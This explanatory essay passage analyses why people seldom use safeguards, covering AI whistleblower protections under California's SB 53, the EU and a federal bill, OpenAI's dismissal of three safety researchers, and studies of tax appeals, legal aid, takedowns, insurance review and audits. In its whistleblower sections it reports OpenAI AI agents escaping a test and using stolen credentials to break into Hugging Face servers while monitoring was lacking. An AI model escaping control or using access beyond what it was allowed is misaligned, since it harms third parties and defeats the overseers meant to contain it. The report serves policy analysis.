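Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds a security flaw that creates a 1 per cent chance of someone stealing a model and doing $1 billion of damage with it. If telling a regulator would halve that chance, her report has an expected value to the public of $5 million. She would spend $20,000 on a lawyer, and she sees a 20 per cent chance of dismissal, which would cost her $600,000 in pay and shares, so her expected cost is $140,000. In the earlier formula, *B* is close to zero because none of the $5 million would go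 to her. She risks the loss *L* even if she is right, since an employer may resent an accurate report more than a mistaken one.

If ten colleagues know about the same flaw, each can hope that somebody else will report it. Some people report anyway, out of conscience or because they expect their managers to be grateful. But a law that only limits the reporter's losses still relies on her willingness to bear the remaining losses for other people's benefit.

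### The case for keeping reports inside

AI companies have good reasons to stop employees from taking concerns to outsiders. A description of a security flaw can help a thief as much as a regulator, and a rival would pay a great deal for the design of a leading model. OpenAI has particular cause for worry. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

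A colleague may also be better placed than an official to deal with the problem. She can read the logs, ask whether another team has already fixed it, and stop a test the same afternoon. An employee who has seen only part of the evidence may be wrong, and a public accusation can do damage before anyone checks it.

Some specialists in whistleblower law accept part of this argument. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization. Bullock says California law protects people who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not people who give information to private outsiders or the press. He adds that it probably shouldn't protect the second group.

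The case for internal reporting depends on managers acting on the reports. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a letter from twenty Democratic members of Congress. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter relied on *The New York Times* for this account.

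OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitoring software, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Better monitoring could therefore have helped, as the two employees had apparently thought. They had reported the problem early and internally, as an employer would want, but their report did not prevent the break-in.

### What a reporter can lose

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so dismissal can cost an employee far more than her salary. An employee who leaves normally keeps her *vested* shares, which she has already earned, and loses the unvested ones, which she would have received by staying. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose their vested shares too.

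Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused. He risked nearly $2 million, which was 85 per cent of his family's net worth according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). AIWI cites a LessWrong forum post that counted more than 500 former employees bound by such agreements, only five of whom were publicly known to have been released. Others may have been released without saying so.

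Kokotajlo's refusal brought the agreements to public attention. If everyone had signed, outsiders might never have known to ask about them. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

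Other losses are harder to measure in money. An engineer whose visa depends on her employer may have to leave the country if it dismisses her. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a reputation for disloyalty at one can hurt her chances of working at the others. Her partner may work for one too. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI, and that California's new law, unlike the EU's whistleblower directive, does not protect family members.

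Winning in court may not undo the damage to a whistleblower. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and, by AIWI's account, then faced surveillance and sanctions. AIWI says his reports to American regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. He brought two legal cases, won both and received about £10,000 in compensation, but he still has no job.

### What California protects

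California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, was the first American state law to include protections for AI whistleblowers. It covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known members of the first group, and only OpenAI in the second. More companies have probably crossed both thresholds since.

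SB 53 protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of SB 53 or any other law. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false statements about those risks. Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

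A smaller group, called "covered employees," can report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. They are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI finds this definition unclear. It might include everyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can count as a critical safety incident, or it might include only a few members of the safety team. An employee who isn't clearly covered may have to risk her job before a court decides whether the law protected her.

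A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise in one of three ways.

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.
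- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

This protection does not cover someone who reports the risk of a cyberattack in which a human directs the model, however large the possible damage, or someone who foresees hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. New York's general whistleblower law can cover a danger of significant harm to even one person.

An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in could have described exactly how the agents would escape and still been unable to show that the damage might reach the $1 billion threshold. But if OpenAI's published plan had promised the monitoring that was missing, she could have reported a breach of the plan without estimating deaths or damage. Protection for reporting such breaches may be the most useful in the Act, though it also gives companies a reason to make only vague promises in their plans.

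SB 53 does not protect most contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. It also does not protect independent evaluation firms. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators cut these firms' protections at the last minute, so a confidentiality agreement can stop an evaluator from telling a regulator what it found. Both are advocates, and Koch founded AIWI, but LawAI confirms the omission.

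### An anonymous channel and a small fine

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. Whoever handles a report must send the employee monthly updates. The board must receive a summary of reports and responses every quarter, which makes it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

The more specific an anonymous report is, the easier it is to identify its author. If only four people saw a failed test, the author of a report describing it must be one of them. Losing anonymity is more serious because the Act lets an employee use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under the Act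 if the company punishes her.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The stronger deterrent is a lawsuit, in which the employee can seek damages and a court order against the retaliation. But this means she has to use a second safeguard to enforce the first, suing an employer with far more money, quite possibly while looking for work.

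It is also unclear what a successful report would achieve. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey, without saying how many people answered, in which every respondent from a leading AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

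Officials have since shown more interest than those respondents expected. The attorney general's office announced that it was hiring an AI expert, and around the start of October 2026 it issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. An employee with relevant evidence would now have investigators to give it to, at least while the investigation lasts.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

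That same week, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation found that they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

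Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and discovered that they had set their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt to delete themselves. Greenblatt was working at the time for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Because neither side could produce the deleted messages, the suspicion would be hard to confirm or dispel.

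The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and did nothing beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their individual accounts differ.

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and gave no more details.
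- Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still reach because of an IT error by OpenAI, and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni had worked on a commitment between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning understandable to humans. He says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations.

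The last two accounts of what happened inside OpenAI come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece that sides with the researchers. Koch also notes that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Nolan concludes that the three probably would not qualify for whistleblower protection. If they gave information to a private safety group, as OpenAI suspects, California law does not cover disclosures to that recipient. If they told nobody anything confidential, as they say, they may not have made a protected report at all. A company could dismiss an employee for being too friendly with outside evaluators, and a law that protects people who make reports might not apply.

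The twenty members of Congress asked OpenAI on 29 October to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November. Congress can ask such questions without a complaint from the researchers, but a company does not have to reply to a letter.

The effect on other staff could be larger than the effect on the three. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. If they are right, some employees will now keep quiet about problems that only they know about.

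### Why motive is hard to prove

Retaliation is illegal only if the employer acted because of a protected report, and an employer can nearly always give another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders who know only the order of events can't tell who is right, because an employee who complains may be dismissed for the complaint or for real misconduct.

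A company can use a true accusation against an employee to hide retaliation. Suppose 100 people at a company break its rule against disappearing messages in one year, and five of them have also raised safety concerns. The company dismisses three of those five and two of the other 95. Everyone it dismissed had broken the rule, but those who had raised concerns were about 28 times as likely to lose their jobs. A court that saw all 100 cases would have good reason to suspect retaliation, but a dismissed employee sees only her own case, while the company has the records of the rest.

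California's law helps with part of this problem. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. In the example, the company would have to explain why it kept 93 of the other 95 rule-breakers. But she must first link her report to the dismissal. If she reported anonymously, the company can say it didn't know she wrote the report, and she may have no evidence that it did.

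"Loss of trust" is especially hard to test as a reason. If OpenAI told Balesni what he says it did, both accounts could be accurate, because the company may sincerely have lost trust in him for talking to people who worry about AI safety. The legal question would then be whether that was a legitimate reason, which depends on whether those conversations were part of his job and what he said in them.

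### Europe's channel and the bills in Congress

The EU's AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. People can submit reports in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 working days whether it can handle the case, and reports back within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The tool is separate from the complaint form for the general public, which requires a name.

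For the first eight months, confidentiality was the main protection for people who used the tool. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which bans retaliation, was due to cover reports about breaches of the AI Act only from 2 August 2026. Anyone who reported in the spring therefore took a larger legal risk than someone who waited until the autumn, but waiting could mean reporting a danger too late.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by late August 2026. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The table compares the three.

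| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower tool | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Open since November 2025 | Proposed |
| Who | Employees | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers | Employees, plus contractors in the June 2026 version |
| What they can report | Violations of law, and for some employees catastrophic risks | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Violations of law, and "substantial and specific" dangers |
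| Scale of harm required | None for violations, very high for other risks | None | No catastrophe required |

Someone who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in could meet the federal bill's standard more easily than California's, because she would not have to predict a billion dollars of damage. The bill's phrase "substantial and specific" comes from a law that has protected federal employees for decades, so courts already have experience with it. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill would bar contracts that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration, where the public would not hear about them. All three argue that Congress should go further than the bill in protecting whistleblowers.

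Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders who doubt their own government's expertise might report to the EU's AI Office instead. That could work for an insider who stays anonymous, but one whose employer identified her might have no protection in either place. SB 53 lists California's attorney general and federal authorities as outside recipients for reports of catastrophic risk, but not the AI Office. The EU's rules may be little help to someone with a Californian contract and employer.

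### Paying people to report

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to the collapse of the energy company Enron. The act protects employees who report fraud at listed companies. In response to the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which also allows the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to share the money from large penalties with the people whose tips led to them. These awards raise *B*, whereas protection against retaliation alone leaves it close to zero.

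The engineer in the earlier example expected to lose $140,000 by reporting. If one report in ten led to an award, the award would have to be at least $1.4 million for her to break even on average. An award of that size is plausible when a bank pays a penalty of hundreds of millions. Under SB 53 the largest penalty for a violation is $1 million, so even if the state gave her all of it, the award would be less than she needed.

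A danger that breaks no law produces no penalty to share with a whistleblower, and these are often the dangers that AI insiders say they worry about most. An award scheme for AI would need much larger fines or a separate fund, and someone would have to decide what preventing a disaster was worth. Employers could fairly object that large awards would tempt staff to take a problem straight to the government instead of helping to fix it, or to report suspicions they had not checked. Letting employees keep their place in the queue for an award if they report internally first would reduce the risk that they bypass the company.

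### How often insiders report

AIWI has tried to document what happens to people who speak up. It examined more than 70 cases and published 22. Six involve named people, and in the other 16, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. AIWI used public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment, but did not contact the companies.

All six named people raised their concerns internally before going outside the company, which suggests that whistleblowers don't rush to the press. AIWI also reports some change at the company in every case. At Microsoft, for example, Shane Jones complained that an image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft later updated some safety features but never withdrew the product.

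AIWI could find only cases that became public, so these results can't show how often reporting works. Three of the six people founded organizations active in AI accountability, and one still works for the company concerned. But people who gave up and moved to another industry are less likely to appear among these cases.

The anonymous cases come from about a single year, while the six named ones unfolded over several years. In one anonymous case, from April 2025, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 cases and xAI for five. Those companies may have had more problems, more employees willing to talk, or more reporters calling them.

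Bullock says that telling a journalist is one of the routes Californian law does not protect. Insiders who chose it relied on anonymity instead, which can fail. One of AIWI's anonymous cases concerns a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team reportedly built to compare news stories containing leaked information with internal messages and documents, to work out which employees had access to that information. A company has a legitimate interest in finding someone who sells its secrets, but the same search would also find someone who had reported a danger.

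We can't tell from AIWI's list whether insiders prefer the press to official channels, because official reports are confidential and would not usually appear in it. AIWI is also running an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover barriers to speaking up and how companies deal with concerns, and all of them are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. People who answer an advocate's survey about whistleblowing probably have more worries than their colleagues, so the survey may be better evidence of what deters people from speaking up than of how many are deterred.

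Counts of reports from the official channels would help, though even a complete count would leave out employees who saw a danger and said nothing. California's first public summary of employees' reports is due from January 2027. The European Commission's page about the AI Office tool explains how to send a report but does not give the number received.

Investigators could estimate how often people use these channels by asking, after each incident that a company has to disclose, who had known of the danger beforehand, whom they had told and what happened next. The estimate would be partial, because it would cover only dangers that turned into incidents and not those that nobody has discovered. In the Hugging Face case, if the lawmakers' account is right, at least two people had known enough to warn their executives.

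## Ways to make safeguards work without costly action

Safeguards can be made to depend less on the person who would bear the burden of using them. For example, if every disclosed incident triggered an investigation, it would begin whether or not an employee had spoken up. Governments can make decisions less burdensome to challenge, increase the penalties decision-makers face for errors, or have someone check decisions without waiting for a complaint.

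### Help with the paperwork

Dallas County in Texas proposes a market value for every home each year and taxes the owner accordingly. An owner who thinks the value is too high can protest online for free, and if she misses her hearing, the county drops the protest. In the earlier formula, *L* is zero and *c* is perhaps an evening's work. Yet only 8.4 per cent of owners protested on their own in 2020. About 70 per cent of those who did won, and the average saving was $485 in the first year.

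In *My Taxes are Too Darn High*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020) ran an experiment with 78,462 households to find out what stopped the others. Shortly before the deadline, they sent a letter to 50,394 of these households, chosen at random. A basic version explained step by step how to file. A fuller version also gave owners an argument they could copy onto the form, which named a similar home nearby that had recently sold for less than the county's valuation.

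The protest rate was 8.7 per cent among households that got no letter. The basic letter raised it by 1.8 percentage points and the fuller letter by 3.5, so about half of the fuller letter's effect came from giving people an argument.

Nathan and colleagues also estimated the trouble of filing in dollars. Texas limits how fast the taxable value of a main home can rise, so some owners stand to save less from a protest than others. By comparing owners just above and just below the limit, they estimated that an extra $100 of savings raises the share who protest by 2.14 points. The fuller letter raised that share by 4.98 points, after adjusting for letters that never arrived or went unread. An extra $232 of savings would have had the same effect. That is a high invocation cost for a free form, and it is a minimum, because people who got the letter still had to file.

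The additional protests succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent in the group without letters. This is rare evidence about people who normally stay silent. We can't tell from insurance appeals whether patients who accept a denial have weaker cases than those who appeal, but this experiment led some owners to protest who otherwise wouldn't have, and their cases were nearly as good. They may have had better cases than most silent owners, though, because the experiment included only homes for which a cheaper comparable sale existed. Winning also doesn't prove that the county was wrong. Appraisal officials in Texas told the researchers that many owners protest to complain about high taxes, and some protest even when the county has valued their home below an independent estimate.

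General help may not reach the people who need it most. Among owners with homes worth over $500,000, 42 per cent protested, either themselves or through paid agents, compared with 8.9 per cent of those with homes worth under $100,000. Nathan and colleagues therefore recommend aiming letters at disadvantaged groups. In a survey experiment with homeowners in Indiana, Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, found that a lack of information and an expectation of discrimination both contribute to the lower appeal rate among minority owners. Even targeted letters may therefore not be enough, because instructions do not address the expectation of discrimination.

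### Free lawyers

Some cases need more than a letter. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron and colleagues, 2001) reports an early randomised trial of free legal help for low-income tenants facing eviction in New York City. Courts gave final judgment against 22 per cent of tenants with a lawyer and 51 per cent of those without. Cases with lawyers took longer but involved fewer motions. The effect did not depend on the merits of the case, so lawyers presumably helped some tenants who deserved to lose as well as many who didn't.

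Greiner and colleagues got different results in Massachusetts. In one trial, they offered some tenants a lawyer for the whole case and others only for negotiations and mediation on the day of the hearing. In another, Greiner and Pattanayak worked with a student legal service that represents people in appeals over unemployment benefits. The research network J-PAL summarises the two trials in *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* and *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) reports the largest trial to date, in which 307 tenants in Memphis were offered free lawyers and compared with 833 others.

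| Trial | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York tenants | A lawyer and no lawyer | Judgments against 22% and 51% |
| Massachusetts tenants, 184 cases | A lawyer for the whole case and for one day | No difference in who kept their home |
| Massachusetts unemployment appeals, 207 cases | An offer of representation and a list of other services | No detectable difference in wins, decisions 16 days later |
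| Memphis tenants, 1,140 cases | A lawyer and almost no help | Judgments 22.5 points lower, from 61% |

The comparison groups explain part of the disagreement. All the Massachusetts tenants were offered some legal help, so that trial tested only whether more help was better. In the unemployment trial, 39 per cent of people who got no offer found a representative elsewhere. That trial was also so small that it could have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

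Another explanation is that the unemployment agency did much of a lawyer's work. Its staff collected the documents, and the judge began the questioning. Where a tribunal investigates like this, people may manage well enough without a lawyer. Paying officials to gather the evidence could be a better use of public money than paying lawyers to do it, and it would also help people who never look for a lawyer.

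In Memphis, the effect of giving tenants lawyers depended on whether emergency rent aid was available. For the first part of the trial, lawyers could help tenants apply to a fund that paid overdue rent. After the fund closed in January 2023, the lawyers' effect on judgments within 180 days fell by about three-quarters, to eight percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Tennessee law favours landlords, so a tenant who owes rent often has no good defence for a lawyer to raise. Like the Dutch parents, these tenants had a low *p* because of the law itself.

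Tenants still wanted the lawyers. In a survey where their answers could determine what they received, they valued a lawyer at $691 on average, although one cost $250 to $325. The most common reason, given by 63 per cent, was that a lawyer reduces stress. Judging a programme only by the cases it wins would leave out this benefit.

Large programmes can also impose costs on people who never go to court. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) studied New York City's guarantee of free legal help in eviction cases as it spread across the city. Within two years, advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month, and they rose more where evictions had been more common.

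### Making errors expensive

Making challenges easier to bring raises the usage rate, *u*, but a decision-maker may still lose little when a challenge succeeds. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, tested a way to increase both usage and that loss. In a laboratory at Tilburg University, 148 students played a game based on copyright takedowns, in which one player acted as the platform and the other as the creator of a post.

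1. The platform had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" stood for removing a post and "no" for leaving it up. The creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze.
2. A removal cost the creator four tokens. A wrongful removal cost the platform nothing, but each post it wrongly left up added ten percentage points to its risk of losing everything it had earned in that set of five rounds.
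3. The creator could pay two tokens to object. Three times out of four, the objection had no effect. Otherwise the platform had to reconsider or lose one token.
4. In about half of the groups, a creator whose objection failed could pay five more tokens to go to an outside body, which was always right. If she won, she got back the four tokens and received eight more, and the platform had to pay.

Without the outside body, objecting lost the creator at least one token on average, because she paid two for at most a one-in-four chance of recovering four. With it, she could spend seven tokens for a chance to win 12, which was worthwhile on average if she was at least 58 per cent sure of her case. The design therefore encouraged strong complaints and discouraged guesses. The table shows results from the last 15 rounds, once players had learned the game.

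| | No outside body | Outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed at first, share of all decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Posts wrongly left up at first, share of all decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Removals the creator contested | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |

Platforms wrongly removed fewer posts but wrongly left more up, and the fall in their total errors was not statistically significant. Most of the gain in final accuracy came from the outside body correcting mistakes after a complaint. The threat of paying made platforms more accurate on easy mazes, where correct first decisions rose from 61 to 74 per cent. It made no difference on hard mazes, presumably because platforms couldn't do better in 15 seconds.

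With the outside body, platforms earned about 13 per cent less per round and creators about 13 per cent more, while their combined earnings barely changed. However, the game left out the copyright owner, made the outside body's rulings binding, and did not account for the mistakes a real reviewer makes. Fiala and Husovec point out that the proposal for the EU's Digital Services Act had a similar design, in which decisions were binding and the platform paid the winner's costs. The final Act kept the payments but made the decisions non-binding, which may be why users who win against Meta so rarely get their posts restored.

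The party that makes a false accusation could also pay. A model described on the Oxford Law Blogs would penalise copyright owners for wrongful notices. The penalty would be linked to the damages they could have claimed if the notice had been right, which would make them check more carefully before sending notices. But somebody would still have to prove that a notice was wrong, so the penalty would rarely apply if few users object.

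### Independent review without a request

When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an outside reviewer. Private Medicaid plans and marketplace plans have no equivalent. In 2025, insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47 per cent in private Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in the marketplace. These rates are consistent with the inspector general's suggestion that automatic review makes insurers more careful.

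The rates do not prove the inspector general's point, though. The three programmes cover different patients and services under different rules, and reversal rates vary more between insurers within each programme than the averages vary between programmes. In Medicaid, which has no automatic review, KFF found that UnitedHealth overturned 81 per cent of appealed denials and CVS only 22 per cent. Comparing one insurer across programmes removes some of these differences. Centene overturned more than 90 per cent in Medicare Advantage and 54 per cent in the marketplace, which supports the inspector general, but this is a single company with different customers in each programme. A state could run a better test by introducing automatic review in its Medicaid plans region by region and checking whether reversals rose in each region when the review began.

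The Medicare Advantage rule requires the patient or doctor to make the first appeal, and nearly nine in ten denials in 2024 were never appealed. An insurer could close this gap by sending every denial of expensive care to a second reviewer.

Sometimes it is better to make fewer decisions. According to KFF, some insurers run "gold card" programmes, which exempt doctors from at least some prior authorization if the insurer nearly always approves their requests, say 90 per cent of the time. When a doctor doesn't need approval, the insurer can't wrongly refuse it. But the insurer will pay for some care it would have refused, and patients of other doctors don't benefit.

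### Auditing decisions nobody challenged

Where reviewing every decision would cost too much, a random sample can show how often unchallenged decisions are wrong. The sample needed is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the error rate the auditors expect and *d* is the margin of error they will accept, with 95 per cent confidence. If they expect about 10 per cent of decisions to be wrong and want to be within three percentage points, they need 384 files. The total number of decisions isn't in the formula, so the same sample serves an agency that makes 50,000 decisions almost as well as one that makes a million.

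Suppose a benefits agency makes a million decisions a year. People challenge 3 per cent of them, and half of the challenges succeed. By the method used for insurance denials, those figures put the error rate between 1.5 and 98.5 per cent. Experts then examine 400 randomly chosen unchallenged decisions and find 40 wrong. The estimated error rate for all decisions is now 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.10, or about 11 per cent, and the true rate is very probably between 8 and 14 per cent. At $200 a file, the audit costs $80,000.

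An audit of 400 files can miss a rare fault, such as software that confuses two people with the same name. If the fault affects one decision in a thousand, the audit has a two-in-three chance of missing it. The agency would need about 4,000 files to get equally precise results for each of ten regions.

The audit also helps only the 40 people whose files it included, out of an estimated 97,000 with uncorrected errors. A regulator could give the audit more effect by charging the decision-maker for the estimated harm to everyone. The credit-reference agency in the earlier example wrongly marked down 5,000 people, costing each of them $300, but had no reason to buy a $200,000 check because so few complained. If an audit of 400 reports found 20 wrong, the regulator would estimate the harm at $1.5 million, with a margin of error of about $0.9 million to $2.1 million. Setting the charge at the bottom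 of that range would address the agency's fair objection to paying for bad luck in the sample, and would still make the check worth buying.

Auditors should not let a decision-maker predict which files they will choose. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019), in *Slippery Fish*, tested inspection schedules in a large randomised trial with Chilean vendors who sold fish illegally. Unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales more than predictable ones, because vendors who knew the schedule hid their stock. More frequent visits could backfire, because vendors learned faster how to cheat. An insurer that knows which week's denials an auditor will examine can likewise be careful only in that week.

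### Reopening similar cases

A law could also require a decision-maker that loses one challenge to look for other people with the same problem. In Australia, Robodebt could have ended years earlier if the government had been required to reopen every debt based on income averaging after a tribunal first ruled against the method.

In the earlier formula, this duty raises *K* from the cost of reversing one decision to the cost of reversing all similar ones. If a reversal costs $400 and the same fault affected 2,000 people, losing one case could cost the decision-maker $800,000. That would give it good reason to fix the fault, but also to fight the first challenger much harder, or to pay her quickly as a "gesture of goodwill" without admitting anything.

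An independent body could reduce that temptation by deciding when the duty applies, and by counting goodwill payments as well as formal defeats. It would also need to define what counts as a similar case. This is easy when software has applied one wrong rule to everybody, but hard when each official has misjudged different facts. A simple trigger would be a set number of reversals for the same type of decision, such as five in a year, after which the decision-maker must review a random sample of the rest.

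### Appeals drafted by AI

AI could do more than any letter to make challenging a decision easier, because it can read a person's documents and answer questions about their case. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) tested this in Dallas County. They gave 645 households a website with personalised information, filing instructions and evidence for a property tax appeal. A random half of the households also got an AI chatbot, and 78 per cent of those used it.

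The chatbot raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4 to 50.5 per cent. Both groups already had the kind of help that the earlier letters provided, so this gain was beyond what that help alone achieved. Records of clicks and conversations suggest that the chatbot mainly helped people judge the evidence. A summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* gives the example of working out which nearby home best supported an owner's case.

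The households were not typical. The researchers sent 45,200 postcards to recruit them, but only about one in 70 took part, and those who did were probably already thinking of appealing. The gain also seemed smaller for minority owners and for owners with less education or cheaper homes. These differences were imprecise but all in the same direction. A tool that everyone can use may therefore still widen the gap between those who appeal and those who don't.

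Many people already use general AI tools without waiting for an official chatbot. In a companion survey described in the same summary, 40 per cent of Texas homeowners who had appealed without an agent said they had used a tool such as ChatGPT.

A few hundred extra appeals do not strain a large county, but giving millions of people the same tool could. Suppose a tribunal can decide 1,000 appeals a month and receives 900, of which 60 per cent are justified. AI drafting then raises the number received to 1,500. The table shows two scenarios, one in which 60 per cent of the 600 extra appeals are also justified and one in which only 40 per cent are. The tribunal decides appeals in the order they arrive.

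| Each month | Before AI drafting | Extra appeals equally strong | Extra appeals weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals filed | 900 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Justified appeals filed | 540 | 900 | 780 |
| Appeals decided | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Justified appeals decided | 540 | 600 | 520 |
| Backlog after a year | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

If the extra appeals are weaker, the tribunal helps fewer victims of error than before, and after a year a new appellant waits six months. If they are just as strong, as the Dallas letters suggest they might be, the tribunal helps only 60 more people a month, because it had room for only 100 more cases. Making it easier to file therefore achieves little once reviewers are fully occupied. With room for all 1,500 appeals, the tribunal could have reached up to 360 more justified cases a month.

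The decision-maker can relieve the pressure by settling. In 2020, Dallas County resolved 44 per cent of direct protests informally, by email or telephone, and 35 per cent at a formal hearing. But if a county gives a reduction to everyone who sends a plausible form, appeals become a discount for people who file rather than a way to correct errors. To raise the same revenue, the county would have to collect more from people who don't file.

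A tribunal could charge a fee to discourage weak complaints, but a fee also deters poor people with good cases. A deposit that winners get back deters weak cases more than strong ones. With a $50 deposit, someone with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects to lose $10, while someone with a 10 per cent chance expects to lose $45. Fiala and Husovec suggest that presenting a fee as a deposit could encourage more people with good cases to complain. People who can't spare $50 would need an exemption.

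Limits on repeated complaints, like the one Google Maps applies to each decision, burden honest users less, but they would do little here because the extra appeals come from many people who each file once.

Automated rejection is the cheapest response but also the riskiest, because software trained on past appeals might learn to reject unusual ones, including those that reveal a new fault. A tribunal could instead use software to sort appeals, have a person make every refusal, and check the sorting by sending a random sample of low-ranked appeals straight to a full hearing. With perfect sorting, the tribunal in the last column of the table would decide all 780 justified appeals each month instead of 520.

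### The costs of automatic review

Automatic review avoids the problem of who appeals, but it puts every case in the queue. Reviewing all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 would have meant nearly nine times as many reviews as there were appeals. Leaving aside any effect on how carefully the first decision is made, a second review is worth its cost when

*e* × *s* × *h* > *k*

where *e* is the error rate, *s* the share of errors the reviewer catches, *h* the harm from each error and *k* the cost of a review. If 13 per cent of refusals of nursing care are wrong, the reviewer catches half of them, and each wrongful refusal costs the patient $16,000, a review is worth about $1,040. That would easily cover an hour or two of a doctor's time. If 2 per cent of removed holiday photographs are wrongful removals and each one costs the user $5, a review with the same success rate is worth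 five cents. Random audits make more sense there.

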